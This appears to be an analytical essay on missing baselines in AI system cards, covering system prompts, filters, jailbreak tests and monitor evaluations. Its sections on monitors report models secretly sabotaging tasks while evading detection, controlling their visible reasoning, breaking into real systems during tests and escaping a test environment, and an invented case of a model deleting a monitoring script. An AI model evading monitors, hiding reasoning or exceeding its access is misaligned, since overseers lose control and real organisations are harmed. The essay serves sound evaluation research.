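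Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that developers rarely published results both before and after mitigation. The two cards in the table do better, especially on agent guards, for which they give rates with the guard on and off. But Google's cards for its Flash models still give only changes from the previous version, and even the better cards sometimes describe one arm of a comparison without giving a number. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of its new model run simulated influence campaigns on social media. This version scored 29.5 out of 32 at discouraging people from voting and 28.5 at inflaming political divisions. Anthropic reports that the fully trained model refused these tasks, but doesn't give a refusal rate.

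### Instructions that developers can switch off

The clearest comparison in Anthropic's card concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. Anthropic sent single harmful requests to its models through the API without a system prompt, and then in the Claude app with one. These failure rates, the shares of requests on which the model helped with the harm, follow from the published scores:

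| | No system prompt | Claude app | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% |

Fable 5.1 is the worst of the four models in the left column and nearly tied for best in the middle column. The left column is the relevant one for a company that builds its own product on the API, unless the company writes similar instructions itself.

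The 91% reduction may overstate how much harm the instructions prevent. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request and then add practical details meant to make drug use safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many of these answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

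The instructions also help more on some subjects than on others. In longer conversations about child safety, they raised the share in which Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from 84% to 100%. In longer conversations about elections, the share was 90% without them and 88% with them, well within the margin of error. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from zero to 0.34% with the instructions.

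OpenAI similarly tested Astra with and without "safety context", a system that gives the model warning signs from a user's other conversations. The test used conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger.

OpenAI didn't do this for Astra's protections for teenagers. Both Astra and Sol had those protections during the tests, so Astra's better scores show that it follows the standards for teenagers more closely than Sol does, but they don't measure how much the protections achieve. OpenAI can't simply remove the new protections, because it built them into Astra's training. But many of them apply only when the system knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so OpenAI could send the same prompts as an adult user and see how much the answers change.

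### Filters: the cost has a baseline, the benefit often doesn't

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their filters, which makes each an unusually good baseline for the other. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put both in one table of capability scores for the first time. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity filters, though the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

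Readers can therefore see how much the filters reduce performance on ordinary work, but they can't make the same comparison for attacks because Anthropic gives exploit-writing scores only for Mythos.

Anthropic compared Fable, with its filters and fallbacks, to Mythos alone in its audit of misaligned behaviour. Fable scored as slightly less aligned because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic notes that the fallback models may be less able to give dangerous help. If so, the filters may still reduce the harm from bad answers, even though the audit counts more of them.

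OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave out its classifier filters. OpenAI explains that the tests measure only one layer of its defences and that its classifiers make jailbreaks "much more difficult" in the actual product. That is plausible, but the tests can't show how much more difficult, because the classifiers are off in every arm. Running the classifiers on the answers OpenAI already collected would give a first estimate.

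### Comparing one pair of model and monitor with another

Anthropic tests its monitors by telling a model to do an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. An attempt succeeds if the model completes the harmful task and a separate monitor doesn't flag it. On LinuxArena, where the model works on a real Linux machine, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

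Anthropic had meanwhile upgraded the monitor it uses on its own staff's work, so it also compared the new pair of model and monitor with the old pair:

| Model | Monitor | Undetected sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, reasoning on or off | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1, reasoning on | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.9% |
| Mythos 5.1, reasoning off | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% |

Testing both models against one monitor shows that the new model is better at evading detection. Comparing the pairs shows whether oversight as a whole has become weaker, which matters more for a decision to deploy. The middle row supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 isn't significantly more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview was when Anthropic deployed it. But the figure in the bottom row is almost 50% higher than the one in the top row, so the conclusion depends on how often the model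 works with its reasoning off.

These tests have no arm without a monitor, but readers can infer that baseline from the results. With reasoning off and instructions to write very little, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts. Since 22% of attempts succeeded undetected, the monitor must have flagged a little over half of the completed sabotage. The monitor gave its verdict only after reading the whole record, so that share measures detection, not prevention.

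In a similar test called SHADE-Arena, Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in about 25% of attempts when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and 16–17% when the monitor could. This suggests letting the monitor read the reasoning cuts undetected sabotage by about a third, although the test had only 24 tasks.

Results from real use are harder to compare. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's work suggested that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did, but may misrepresent the user's wishes to other agents slightly more often. Anthropic cautions that the possible increase in misrepresentation may come from changes it made to its mitigations and to the agents' instructions. It describes its tests of the monitoring system in its *Risk Report* (2026), not in the system card.

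Forkast, a news site, reports from OpenAI's card that GPT-5.6 Sol controlled its written reasoning as instructed 16.1% of the time, and Astra did so 60.9% of the time.

Known incidents can also be used to test a search for unknown ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. It later discovered the fourth in records that this search had left out, and then searched about 481 million records. The new search found all four again and nothing else as serious.

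Finding four out of four is encouraging but weak evidence. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an incident nobody has found yet.

### Asking people about a world without the model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes parts of the system card that compare the model with a world without it. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 worked on one about rare-earth metals. Thirteen people in the first group and 14 in the second said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

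These are participants' opinions about what would have happened without the model, which they could not observe. A more direct test would be to give a second group the same task and the same 16 hours without the model, then have graders judge all the work without knowing which group produced it.

It is also unclear whether the participants imagined a baseline without AI, such as working with only a search engine, or one with AI, such as working with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic used for comparison elsewhere in the exercise.

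Graders also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. The newer model could be saving more work, or it could be producing longer submissions that include parts nobody needed. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time needed to reproduce one isn't a good measure of danger by itself.

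### Reasons for leaving a baseline out

Security is the most serious reason for not running an unmitigated arm. In one test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the filters that Anthropic uses for its public models off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The filters were also off in the four break-ins that Anthropic discovered in its own records.

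But in all of these cases the model also had internet access. The institute had turned it on deliberately, as it normally did at the time but no longer does. In the other four cases, a partner had connected the test to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without access. The incidents are therefore a strong argument for isolating unmitigated models, but a much weaker one against testing them, because a developer can't find out what a model can do if a filter blocks every attempt.

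Comparing these runs with filtered ones would give little evidence about whether the filters make the model more careful, because the filters would probably block the model before it started.

Security is also a reason to limit who can run the unmitigated model. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, although OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only copy of Astra. Limiting access makes independent checks harder, but it isn't a reason for a developer that has run the test itself to withhold the compliance rate. An attacker gains little from learning that a model nobody outside the company can use complied with 97% of requests.

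Cost is a better reason to omit some baselines than others. In Gray Swan's coding tests, each arm takes 8,000 attempts. Anthropic paid for two arms on each of six configurations in the stronger test, so half of the 96,000 attempts went to measuring the agents without probes. To save money, a developer could run fewer attempts in both arms, which would keep the comparison but widen the confidence intervals. A baseline for a filter costs less because testers can reuse saved answers instead of running the model twice.

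A twin requires the developer to train a second model. OpenAI credits part of Astra's improvement to changes in its pretraining data. Measuring that effect at Astra's size would take a second pretraining run, which no developer is likely to pay for just to report a baseline. Smaller twins, such as those that Kutasov and colleagues trained, are the realistic alternative, although an effect measured on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

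Sometimes a developer has no unmitigated model to use as a baseline, for example when training mixes helpfulness and refusal from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI can't use this as a general excuse, because Anthropic's card mentions a helpful-only version of the model and OpenAI used one in its biology tests. The excuse never applies to filters, guards and monitors, because a developer can switch them off.

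Sometimes a developer has seen what happened without the mitigation and has to estimate what would have happened with it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI believes, "based on retrospective testing", that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented this.

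How convincing that is depends on the kind of test. If OpenAI ran its safeguards over the recorded actions, it could show that they would have flagged at least one, but not what the models would have done next. It would get much stronger evidence by restarting the models many times from the point of the first block, in an isolated copy of the network.

### Control conditions in research papers

Most of the papers on defences discussed so far include an undefended arm, because they need one to show an improvement. Studies of how often models misbehave can more easily omit a comparator. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise this omission in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a review of research on scheming.

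Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers reported striking conversations in sign language, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from teachers. They think studies of scheming have similar weaknesses, in that they rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have unclear theory, and too readily attribute human motives to models.

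An invented example shows why a control condition matters. Researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, and in 30% of runs it deletes a script that monitors its work. They report that the model disables oversight to protect its goal. Then they run the same task without mentioning any goal, and the model deletes the script in 28% of runs. Most of the deletions evidently have nothing to do with the goal. The model may delete the script because it looks like a leftover file.

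The missing control also affects claims about mitigations:

| | Goal given | No goal given | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| After safety training | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

The left and middle columns together suggest that the training mainly taught the model to be careful with files, whereas the left column alone would suggest that it nearly eliminated scheming. This is still an improvement, since the company keeps its monitoring script either way. But it gives little reason to expect the model to behave better when protecting a goal requires something other than deleting a file.

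Some studies don't need a control. One verified case is enough to show that a model can do something, and a developer deciding whether to release an agent may care more about how often it deletes scripts than about why. Researchers need a control when they claim to know what causes a behavior, or claim that a mitigation has removed that cause.

For agents, the missing condition is often ordinary work, as in the 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks that score only safety.

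### What rules and guidance ask for

The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in 2025. Under these principles, developers should first state what the safeguards have to achieve, then describe their plan, collect evidence that the plan is sufficient, plan further assessments after release, and justify their conclusion. The process mainly addresses whether the residual risk is acceptable. A developer could follow it carefully and still not know how much of the protection comes from a filter and how much from refusal training.

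Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, signatories should give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Outsiders can then test the model before and after mitigation, which addresses part of the problem that Bowen and colleagues described. Anthropic, which covers the Code in its compliance framework, reports that its outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

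Under the Code, a company can also have fewer obligations for a new model if it shows that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, such as the prior version, that has already been through a full assessment. This avoids repeated work on minor updates, but small losses in safety can add up over successive updates unless the reference model stays fixed.

Reporting standards can use the word "baseline" in a different sense. In STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, baselines are mainly the scores of human experts or novices on the same questions, which help readers judge how capable a model is. The standard also covers which version of the model the developer tested and which mitigations were active. Readers need this information to tell whether a low score reflects the model's lack of knowledge or its refusals.
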